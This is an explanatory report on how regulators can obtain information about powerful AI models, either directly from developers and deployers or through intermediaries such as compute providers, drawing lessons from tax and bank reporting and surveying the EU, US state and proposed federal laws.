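# Intermediary and direct reporting duties in AI oversight

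## Who builds, supplies and distributes an AI system, and who can be asked to report

A reporting duty obliges a company to tell a public authority something the authority could not easily find out for itself. In AI, governments mostly want to know who is training powerful models, what those models can do and where people use them. They can ask the company concerned or a firm it depends on, such as the cloud provider that rents it chips or the website that distributes its models.

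A *direct duty* legally requires an organisation that makes or uses an AI system to report on its own activity. An *intermediary duty* requires a firm to report on, check or label what others do through its service. For example, a person who files an income tax return is reporting directly, while a bank that tells the tax office how much interest it paid that person is reporting as an intermediary.

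### From chips to the public

An AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Developers set these numbers through training, which means processing huge quantities of text, images or other examples on specialised chips. Inference means running the finished model, for instance when someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip. Both need chips. The main stage of training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips at once, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

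Few companies own large numbers of AI chips. Chip makers such as Nvidia sell to companies that use the chips themselves or rent them out. A *compute provider* is a firm that lets others use its AI chips, such as a cloud company or the operator of a rented data centre. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing Through the Cloud* that many AI companies rent capacity and use it remotely because building data centres has a large upfront cost. A reseller buys this capacity and rents it out under its own name, so the company with the chips may never deal with the company using them.

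The customer at the end of that line is often a *developer*, an organisation that trains or substantially modifies a model. Many developers start from an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. They may then pass the result to a *model host*, which stores and distributes models made by others or runs them on request. A *deployer* uses the system in its own work or offers it to its customers. *Platforms*, such as social networks and app stores, give the public access to AI applications and the content people make with them.

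Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, call an organisation upstream of another if it supplies something that the other's AI work relies on. They describe these parties as a network, because a firm can be upstream in one deal and downstream in the next. To map it, they started from 36 large model developers, ran automated searches of news articles, press releases and company blogs, and used more than 13,000 documents to identify relationships among about 9,700 organisations. Outsiders who rely on such documents miss private deals and see most about the big developers, so this method is very unlikely to find a small firm renting chips through a reseller.

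One company can also fill several roles. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, divides the industry into five layers: computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and a few others work in most or all of them. The large listed American firms averaged two layers each in the early 2000s and now average three to four.

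A company that trains a model in its own data centre and offers it in its own app has no outside intermediary to report on it. Heim and colleagues would extend a compute provider's obligations to such in-house use, so that a firm could not avoid them by not counting itself as a customer. This would close a gap in the wording, but the company would still be reporting on itself.

### Four duties that go by the name of reporting

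People use "reporting" and "transparency" loosely for four obligations. A company may have to report to a regulator, publish information, keep records that an inspector can demand, or check a customer and, if necessary, refuse to serve it.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to report, publish and keep records. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer whose model reaches a set size must notify the Commission within two weeks. Developers must publish a summary of the model's training content. They must also keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for such models, on request, though some open-source models are exempt.

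These obligations differ in how they help a regulator. A report arrives without a request, so it can reveal a company the regulator had never heard of. Documentation in a company's files helps only an official who already knows which company to ask. Authors, journalists and competitors can check a published summary for errors, though the company will have written it with those readers in mind. The Act also requires developers to give documentation to firms that build on their models, but this does not directly inform the regulator.

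Heim and colleagues distinguish keeping records from reporting them, partly to protect customers' privacy. Under their scheme, a compute provider would often keep usage data private unless it found a violation or received a warrant, but a very large training run might justify an unprompted report. They cite airlines as existing intermediaries whose duties include keeping passenger records, verifying identities and refusing boarding to some people.

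Customer checks are even further removed from reporting. *Know-your-customer* (KYC) checks establish who a customer is and who owns or controls it. A United States rule on remote access to advanced chips, in force since 19 November 2026, includes a duty of this kind. As WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally* (2026) explains, the rule covers renting chips in another company's data centre, and it binds both the firms that supply the hardware and those that later operate it. Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers come from China or certain other countries, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The check leads to a sale, a refusal or a licence application, and the government may never have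 a record of a customer who passes.

California law sets separate duties for large online platforms and for sites that offer AI systems for download. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* defines AI systems, these sites and the platforms separately. According to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, platforms must detect and disclose provenance data (marks or metadata that record how content was made), and hosts may not distribute systems that fail the law's requirements. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* gives 1 January 2027 as the starting date for both duties, though a bill to rewrite the law, Senate Bill 1000, was pending in August 2026. As AGORA describes them, neither duty requires a report to a regulator.

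### Size as the trigger

Lawmakers often attach reporting duties to size so that not every student who trains a model has to file a report. *Training compute* is the total number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with chip speed, which is measured in operations per second. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute or chip capacity above which a duty applies.

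The notification duty in the EU AI Act starts at 10^25 FLOP. California's law on the most advanced models uses 10^26 (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The American rule on remote access is based on capacity instead, and applies above 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", a measure of the combined power of the chips in one data centre or a linked group. The choice of measure affects who can report, because a developer can add up the computation used to train its model, while a data-centre operator knows its own capacity before any customer arrives.

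Heim and Koessler defend using training compute as a first filter. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outside party such as a compute provider can check it without seeing the model. They concede that it is a crude proxy for risk, since some models trained with little compute may be dangerous and better methods keep lowering the amount needed for a given ability. They would therefore use a compute threshold to trigger notification and closer testing, and would generally base the choice of safety measures on other evidence.

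It is harder to decide how to count training compute when one company trains a model and another adapts it. California adds the compute used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications to that of the original run. Heim and Koessler would count the original run alone. They argue that fine-tuning usually takes around 1 per cent as much compute and that many firms fine-tune the same model, so constant re-measurement would be impractical. But they also cite estimates that improvements made after the main run can help a model as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute. Counting only the original run is easier, but it can miss a real change in what the model does.

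### An invented example

The following case is invented. A start-up rents 2,000 chips for a month through a reseller, which leases them from a large compute provider. It downloads an open-weight model that handles text and pictures, fine-tunes it on photographs of damaged houses and cars, and uploads the result to a model host. An insurer downloads the adapted model and builds it into an app that shows policyholders how a repaired kitchen would look. One policyholder gets the app to draw a flooded street instead and posts the picture on a social network, where people mistake it for a photograph.

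The start-up and the company that trained the original model are developers, and the insurer is a deployer. The *producer* is whoever made a thing, no matter who files the report. The start-up produced the adapted model, and the policyholder produced the picture using the insurer's app.

| Party | What it knows about the start-up | What it knows about the model | What it knows about its use |
|---|---|---|---|
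| Compute provider | Probably nothing; it bills the reseller | That a customer's job kept 2,000 chips busy | Nothing once the model leaves its machines |
| Reseller | Name and payment details | How much capacity it sold | Nothing |
| Original developer | Nothing | How it trained the starting model | Nothing about downloaded copies |
| Start-up | Everything, including its owners | Its training data, changes and tests | What the insurer chooses to tell it |
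| Model host | An account name and an email address | The files and the start-up's description | The number of downloads |
| Insurer | What the host's page says | The description and its own tests | Its customers, their requests and complaints |
| Social network | Nothing, unless provenance data names it | At most a mark on the picture | Who posted the picture and how far it spread |

*AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes a closely similar case, in which one organisation trains a language model and a maker of healthcare apps fine-tunes it. The paper counts at least four contributors to the finished product, not including suppliers of compute and data. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes the same division of knowledge, in which users understand best what they do with a system but may be unaware of weaknesses found further up the chain.

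The gaps would be wider if the insurer used the model through an online service that the start-up ran. Each company could then add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes the user's request. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that an organisation in such a chain can see only the instructions it wrote itself.

A month on 2,000 chips would normally fall far short of 10^26 operations, so the start-up's own work would not bring it under California's threshold. But if the open-weight model was already close to that threshold, the combined total might cross it, and the original developer holds the figure needed to check.

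### Whom to ask

A regulator should decide whether to ask the start-up or one of the firms it works with based on who has the information, whether that party can link it to the producer, and whether that party has reason to report truthfully.

Some facts are known to only one party. Only the start-up knows what data it used and which tests it skipped. Heim and colleagues think that a compute provider can probably tell training from inference and estimate the amount of compute, but that without access to the customer's code and data it cannot verify the training data or whether a particular test was run. Of the parties in the table, only the social network can see how the flood picture spreads. Open-weight models also run outside monitored environments, as the *International AI Safety Report* points out, so the start-up could answer every question in good faith and still know nothing about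 the picture.

Records are of limited use to a regulator if they lead to the wrong company. The compute provider's accounts would show the reseller as the user of 2,000 chips, which is correct bookkeeping but hides the start-up. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises that firms under the new American rule may need to see their "customers' customers" for this reason. If the start-up is a shell, its name may not be enough either, and the regulator then needs the *beneficial owner*, the person or company that ultimately owns or controls it. Harm is harder to trace than money, and *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) warns that as components multiply and change, it becomes difficult to trace a system's behaviour back to the component or company responsible.

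The main weakness of direct reporting duties is that companies may not report honestly. Heim and colleagues say that self-reporting by AI companies "may not always be reliable", because the companies have growing incentives to obscure their results. A developer just over a threshold, for example, benefits from reporting a lower figure. A compute provider has less to gain from misreporting its customer's figures, but it does not want to lose the customer, and some providers have exclusive partnerships with the developers they would report on. The reseller is in a worse position than either, because it would lose the rental if it truthfully reported that it may not serve a customer.

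## What tax and banking show about making third parties report

Governments required employers and banks to report on other people long before cloud companies existed. Employers tell the tax office what they pay each worker, and workers then declare nearly all of their wages. Banks tell the authorities which customers they suspect of money laundering, but they send so many reports that the useful ones can be hard to find. A bank may have to report both payments and suspicions about the same customer, so the difference in results probably has more to do with what banks must report than with the banks themselves.

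### Making one party responsible for another

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should punish people who might be able to prevent misconduct but are not its main perpetrators or beneficiaries. Examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire people without permission to work. A gatekeeper can stop misconduct by withholding its cooperation, as an auditor does by refusing to sign false accounts. A whistleblower reports the misconduct to the authorities.

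Intermediary duties in AI mix these two roles. A compute provider that must refuse certain foreign customers is a gatekeeper. One that must tell a regulator about a large training run is closer to a whistleblower, although it reports routinely and doesn't need to suspect wrongdoing. Banks have both roles because they must turn some customers away and report others.

Kraakman set four conditions for gatekeeper liability:

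- The misconduct is serious, and the penalties that a state can realistically impose on the wrongdoer do not deter it.
- Gatekeepers do not already have enough private reason to prevent it.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever other suppliers the wrongdoer could use.
- Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

The third condition is hard to meet in a market with many suppliers. A wrongdoer can bribe a gatekeeper, threaten to take its business away, or go to a less careful competitor. A start-up that one compute provider turns down may find a reseller that asks fewer questions, so a duty that covers only the largest providers could push the worst customers towards smaller ones. If the fourth condition fails, gatekeepers face punishment for misconduct they could not have detected at a reasonable cost, which gives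 them reason to raise prices or refuse honest customers who look unusual.

In *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, the political scientists Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017) describe this arrangement more broadly. They argue that regulation usually involves at least three parties: a regulator (R) that makes rules, a target (T) that has to follow them, and an intermediary (I) that stands between the two. They call this the RIT model. The intermediary may monitor the target, supply expertise, help the target comply, or give the public a reason to trust the target. It need not face any penalty for the target's conduct.

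The main danger in this model is that the intermediary has its own goals. *Enriching the RIT framework*, a later article by Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, stresses that it matters who selects the intermediary and how, and lists capture among the things that can go wrong. Capture means that one party bends another's judgement towards its own interests. A target that chooses and pays its own inspector is well placed to do this. Credit-rating agencies are an example, since the companies and governments that issue bonds commonly pay for the ratings. The agencies also gained power over regulators, because American financial rules came to depend on ratings and officials then found it hard to manage without them.

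Collusion is more deliberate than capture. A captured inspector may sincerely believe a generous report, but an employer and a worker who agree on cash wages both know the payslip is false. Better training or clearer standards might correct the inspector, but exposing the collusion would require outside evidence.

### How a second report changes the odds

A short calculation shows how third-party reporting affects a would-be tax evader. Suppose someone hides one dollar of tax they owe. Let p be the chance that the tax office finds out, and let θ be the penalty as a share of the hidden tax. If the tax office doesn't find out, the person keeps the dollar. If it does, the person pays the dollar plus a penalty of θ dollars. The expected gain from hiding the tax is (1 − p) × 1 − p × θ, which simplifies to 1 − p(1 + θ).

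If the penalty is 40 per cent, θ = 0.4. A plumber who takes cash from households might face a 5 per cent chance of detection, so the expected gain is 1 − 0.05 × 1.4 = 0.93, or 93 cents for each dollar hidden. If the plumber instead works for a company that reports the payments to the tax office, and the chance of detection rises to 95 per cent, the result is 1 − 0.95 × 1.4 = −0.33, an average loss of 33 cents. These probabilities are illustrative, but with this penalty, hiding income produces an average loss once the chance of detection passes 1/1.4, or about 71 per cent.

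A government could try to get the same result by raising the penalty. With detection at 5 per cent, the fine would have to exceed 19 times the evaded tax before an evader expected to lose money, and few courts would impose a fine that large on an ordinary taxpayer such as a plumber. This is close to Kraakman's first condition for involving intermediaries, which is that realistic penalties on the wrongdoer are too weak.

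The second report has this effect only if it is true and someone uses it. Let s be the share of hidden payments for which the company reports truthfully and the tax office compares its report with the plumber's return. If the chance of detection is 95 per cent for those payments and 5 per cent for the rest, the overall chance is 0.05 + 0.9s. Hiding remains profitable on average until s reaches about 74 per cent. If the company reports every payment honestly but the tax office compares only half of the reports, the evader's expected gain is 30 cents per dollar. The gain is the same if the office compares every report but the company colludes with the plumber in half of the cases.

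The calculation leaves out fear, shame and honesty, all of which affect what people declare. It also assumes that the plumber knows the chance of being caught. With third-party tax reports, that assumption usually holds because the taxpayer gets a copy.

### Audits in Denmark and the United States

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, analysed an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. Tax inspectors thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year, randomly chosen people in both groups received letters threatening an audit.

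The audits found almost no evasion on income that third parties had reported, but substantial evasion on income that people reported themselves. Third parties reported most Danish income, so overall evasion was modest. People who had been audited or had received a letter later declared more self-reported income, but neither audits nor letters changed the income that third parties reported.

The experiment assigned audits and letters at random, so it gives strong evidence about their effects. It did not randomize which income third parties reported. People with their own businesses differ from employees in other ways, and those differences may explain some of the gap in evasion between self-reported income and income reported by third parties. The letters still support the detection explanation indirectly, because a threat of closer inspection should matter little to someone who already expects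 the tax office to notice a missing amount. Kleven and colleagues concluded that the standard economic model of evasion could explain all their results once it distinguished between the two kinds of income.

The latest American figures show the same pattern on a larger scale. According to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) report *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024), people misreport 1 per cent of income when employers both report it and withhold tax from it. They misreport 6 per cent when third parties report the income but nobody withholds tax, as with many pensions and interest payments. The rate is 55 per cent for income with little or no third-party information, such as the profits of one-person businesses. The IRS projected that this last category of income accounted for $179 billion of unpaid tax in 2022, against $9 billion for wages.

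The difference between 1 and 6 per cent suggests that wages have two protections. The employer reports the wages to the tax authority and also sends it part of the money, so a worker who wants to cheat usually has to claim that money back. An AI regulator that receives reports from compute providers would have only the first protection.

These percentages come from audits of tax years 2014 to 2016. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) explains that the 2022 figures mostly assume taxpayers still behaved as they did then, so they cannot show whether compliance has changed. Bell's *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* (2026) reported in September that the next update was delayed, and the 2022 estimate was still the most recent in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*.

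The larger numbers also depend on a statistical adjustment. Auditors miss some hidden income, so the IRS estimates what the best possible examiner would have found and raises the total accordingly. *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that this step raised estimated underreporting of individual income tax from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, and the figure for one-person businesses from $34 billion to $80 billion. IRS officials told GAO they did not know whether the method overstates or understates the true amount.

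The pattern also appears in audit results before any adjustment. From audits for 2014 and 2015, GAO estimated that about 65 per cent of people with one-person businesses had underreported that income, by an average of about $13,500, while another 7.5 per cent had overreported it. GAO also noted that the IRS cannot clearly separate deliberate evasion from mistakes, so third-party reports may help partly by giving people the right number to copy. That would still be useful in an AI registry, since a developer might miscount its own training compute by accident.

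Third parties can report only what they know. The IRS projected that tax credits accounted for $48 billion of the 2022 tax gap, half of it from a credit for low-income workers. Eligibility for such credits can depend on where a child lives, which an employer has no reason to know. Employers' reports can also be wrong. The IRS projected that employers underreported their own payroll taxes by $40 billion in 2022, though it based that estimate on audits from 2008 to 2010.

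### When banks report suspicions

American banks must generally file a suspicious activity report when they suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves crime. Unlike an interest statement, this report requires judgement, because a bank may know that a customer deposited $9,000 in cash on three successive days without knowing whether the money came from drug sales or a legitimate business.

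A bank can face an enormous penalty for failing to report a launderer, but it loses only a little staff time by reporting an innocent customer. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to US charges over its money-laundering controls and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Federal law protects banks from lawsuits over their reports and forbids them to tell the customers they report, so those customers cannot easily complain or correct a mistake.

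In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts models a bank that monitors transactions and reports suspicious ones to the government, which uses the reports to decide whom to investigate. The government fines the bank for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be laundering. Without a fine, the bank would have little reason to monitor. But as the fine grows, the bank reports transactions that look less and less suspicious. Eventually it reports everything, and the reports no longer help the government tell launderers from other customers.

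In a simplified example with invented numbers, filing a report costs a bank $200, and the fine for missing a launderer is F. The bank files a report whenever the chance that a transaction is laundering, multiplied by F, exceeds $200. It has 1,000 transactions that each have a 20 per cent chance of being laundering, and 100,000 that each have a 0.5 per cent chance.

| | Fine of $10,000 | Fine of $100,000 |
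|---|---|---|
| Chance above which the bank files | 2 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| Reports filed | 1,000 | 101,000 |
| Laundering cases among them | 200 | 700 |
| Cases found if investigators open 1,000 files at random | 200 | About 7 |

With the larger fine, the bank reports 500 more laundering cases, but investigators are far less likely to find any given one. Takáts recommends smaller fines and a fee for each report. In this example, an $1,800 fee would raise the cost of filing a report to $2,000, and the bank would again report only the first group, even with the larger fine.

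The result depends on investigators being unable to sort the files. If banks ranked their suspicions honestly, or software could rank the reports well afterwards, investigators would open the best 1,000 first and the extra reports would do little harm. The number of reports also matters less when police already have a suspect and search the database for the suspect's name, because even a weak report might contain the bank account they need.

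Official evidence suggests that this second use is common. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that collects the reports, received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports from banks and other firms in fiscal year 2023. GAO surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies for a 2020 review and estimated that 72 per cent had used various kinds of bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. The survey shows that the database is useful but provides little evidence about the value of an average report. In 2022 GAO called on the Justice Department to improve its statistics on how agencies use the reports.

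Regulators have since tried to reduce defensive paperwork. In October 2025 FinCEN and the federal bank supervisors told banks that they did not have to document each decision against filing. This makes not filing a little less work, which Takáts's model supports, but it leaves the large penalties in place.

### Conditions for a useful report on AI

A bank's report of the interest it paid is useful largely because the bank recorded the amount for its own accounts, has little to gain from changing it, and sends it to an agency that already expects the customer to report a figure. A compute provider's report on an AI developer could have the same features, but only if the law requires the right information.

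The reporter needs to be independent of the party it reports on. A compute provider is less independent than an employer, because it depends on payments from its customers, while an employer does not usually depend on payments from its workers. If the provider fears losing a customer, or has an exclusive partnership with it, the problem of a target selecting its own inspector returns. Independence has to be checked for each pair of companies, since the same provider may report reliably on a small customer but poorly on its largest.

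The duty should cover a fact that the intermediary already records for its own business. Cloud providers record how much capacity they sell, to whom and for how long, because they need to send bills. A provider that understated a customer's use in those records would also understate its own sales, which its auditors and investors examine. A duty to report customers who seem to be training dangerous models would be much more like a suspicious activity report, and could produce the same flood of reports if providers risked little by raising false alarms and a lot by missing cases. Sales records also do not directly show how many operations a training run used, so a regulator that asks for that number is asking for an estimate.

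The regulator has to compare the intermediary's report with the developer's. Tax offices can do this because both reports carry the same taxpayer number and cover the same sum of money in the same year. Environmental regulators can compare fuel suppliers' sales with the amount power stations report burning. An AI regulator would need a shared identifier that stays the same through resale, and a rule for converting hours of chip use into the operations that a developer counts. Without these, the regulator could miss false reports or find discrepancies between honest ones.

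Comparison also takes staff. GAO noted that by January 2024 the IRS had carried out only three of nine earlier recommendations on its use of third-party reports. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reported in August 2026 that the agency had lost almost 10,000 audit and collection workers since fiscal 2024, and that audit revenue fell 35 per cent in fiscal 2025. Total tax receipts still rose 4.2 per cent that year. Routine reporting and withholding probably helped, though the watchdog warned that the effects of the staff losses might become clearer over time.

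Some of the most useful third-party reports are about people who filed no report of their own. The IRS uses reports from employers, banks and others to estimate the income of people who did not file a tax return on time, and it projected that unfiled and late individual returns accounted for $53 billion of the 2022 tax gap. An AI regulator could similarly use a compute provider's records of a large customer that has never reported to it.

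## What developers and deployers must report themselves

A regulator can check a compute provider's records against a developer's figures only if the developer has filed them. Developers and deployers also hold facts that no supplier could report, such as the results of safety tests or the reason for using a system on a particular group of people. By December 2026, developers who offered models in the European Union or California had direct reporting duties. New York and Illinois had passed laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, and a federal bill was before the US Congress.

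### Duties under the EU AI Act

The Act places most of its duties on the "provider", which Article 3 defines as a person or body that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark. A company that pays a contractor to build a model and sells it under its own brand is therefore the provider, even though the contractor built it. A regulator who reads the filing learns who is legally responsible but may not learn who trained the model.

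Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since 2 August 2025. Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, so notice may be due while the model is still in training. The provider may argue that the model is less dangerous than its training compute suggests, and the Commission decides whether to accept this.

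Annex XI of the Act lists what a provider's technical documentation must contain, including the model's architecture, the type and origin of its training data, the compute and time used in training, and its known or estimated energy use. For a model with systemic risk, the documentation must also describe how the provider tested it and the results. Article 55 requires providers of such models to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

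Deployers have separate duties if they use a "high-risk" system, for example to screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Article 26 requires them to follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Most of these duties produce records that stay with the deployer.

Article 27 requires more of public bodies, private firms that deliver public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using the system, they must assess its effect on people's fundamental rights and send the results to a national supervisor. The assessment covers the system's purpose, how often the deployer will use it, which groups it is likely to affect, how it could harm them and how staff will oversee it. The insurer in the earlier example would have to do this assessment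 if it used AI to price life policies, but not for an app that draws repaired kitchens.

The EU has postponed these deployer duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

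California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to nearly the same companies, because New York and Illinois adopted much of California's wording. Each law covers any "frontier developer", defined as one that has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, counting later modifications. Each adds duties for a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, these laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, wherever its offices are.

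SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The basic report is short and covers items such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

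A large developer must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how it decides that a model is dangerous and what it then does. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. A developer that made no assessment in a quarter could therefore argue that it had nothing to send. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, whereas New York and Illinois require the agency to agree to it.

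New York and Illinois have added a register of large developers. The bill text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement of its names, addresses, contacts and owners. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more, or did in the previous five years, while a publicly traded company must name only those who own 50 per cent or more. The Department of Financial Services will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains almost the same clause, but requires renewal every year rather than New York's every two years.

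| Law | Who reports | Who receives it | Highest penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers, with more duties above 10^25 FLOP | AI Office; the public for the training summary | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Deployers | National supervisors, for some assessments | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
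| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | The public; Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI for the public | The public | None in the Act itself | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As SB 53 | The public; Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
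| Illinois SB 315 | As SB 53 | The public; emergency management agency; Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |

The larger fines in New York and Illinois apply only to large frontier developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must still publish a transparency report, but neither state's main penalty clause covers that company.

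California's AB 2013 applies to much smaller developers. Mondaq explains that the law has no compute threshold and covers companies that materially change a generative AI system for public use, including by fine-tuning. Each must publish a "high-level summary" of its training data under 12 headings, including who owns the data, whether the developer bought or licensed it, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it.

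### The federal rule that never took effect

The US government tried to impose a direct reporting duty before any of these states did. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of the most powerful models. Section 4.2(a) relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government gather information from industry for national defence. The reports were to cover a developer's current and planned training, the security of that training, who owned and held the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. Until the department set its own threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A separate part of the order applied to owners of large computing clusters.

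In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports routine. A company would have had to notify the bureau each quarter if it had carried out a training run above the threshold or planned one in the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. Officials could have known about a planned run before it started, which none of the three state laws provides for.

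President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the proposal never became a final rule. The duty depended on a president's instruction and on an old statute written for other industries, so a new president could end it without a vote in Congress.

The FRONTIER Act would put a similar duty into statute. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and sorts the developers above it into tiers by money:

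- Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and report safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also register with its owners' names, undergo a yearly audit and report every three months on the risks of internal use.
- A very large one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also hire a licensed outside body to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

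A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive the reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, and that this clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that a separate part of the sponsors' wider package would override AB 2013. In September the FRONTIER Act was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined bill might be ready for a floor vote in December.

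### Facts that only one company holds

Some of the facts these laws cover are known only to the developer. It runs the capability tests, decides which results count as dangerous, and knows whether a safeguard was switched on during a test. A copyright owner might find that a model reproduces a particular book, but can't work out the rest of the training data from that.

Models that a developer uses only in-house are the hardest for outsiders to detect. Model hosts don't list them, customers don't complain about them, and no transparency report is due until release. A compute provider might notice the training run, but not what the resulting model can do. The reports on internal use in all three state laws may therefore be the first official sign that such a model exists.

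Only the deployer knows why it bought a system and whom the system affects. Outsiders also need its help to learn how human review works in practice. A bank's logs may show that an employee approved every refusal the software suggested, but not how long the employee had for each case or whether managers discouraged disagreement. The EU's Article 27 assessment covers human oversight before a system is used. The three state laws on frontier models impose no equivalent duty on deployers, and Saxena reported that the federal proposal would place the lightest requirements on companies that only use other firms' AI tools.

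Other parties can confirm the size of a training run, the dates and the identity of the developer, at least approximately. Release dates are public, company registers and audits can confirm names and revenue, and a compute provider's records can support or contradict the reported amount of compute. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, with the aim of making them "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

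### Late, thin and disputed disclosures

Developers published safety information unevenly in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March and published a model card, a short document describing a model and its tests, about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. All three companies had signed voluntary commitments in Seoul in 2024 that included being open about their safety work.

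The companies in these cases broke no law, so the cases mainly show how companies behave when a missed promise carries no penalty. SB 53 would have left less room for argument, because it requires publication before or at the time of release and defines "frontier" by a numerical threshold. But the law does not count a model as released if outsiders receive it mainly to help develop or evaluate it, so a company could still argue over whether an "experimental" model has been released.

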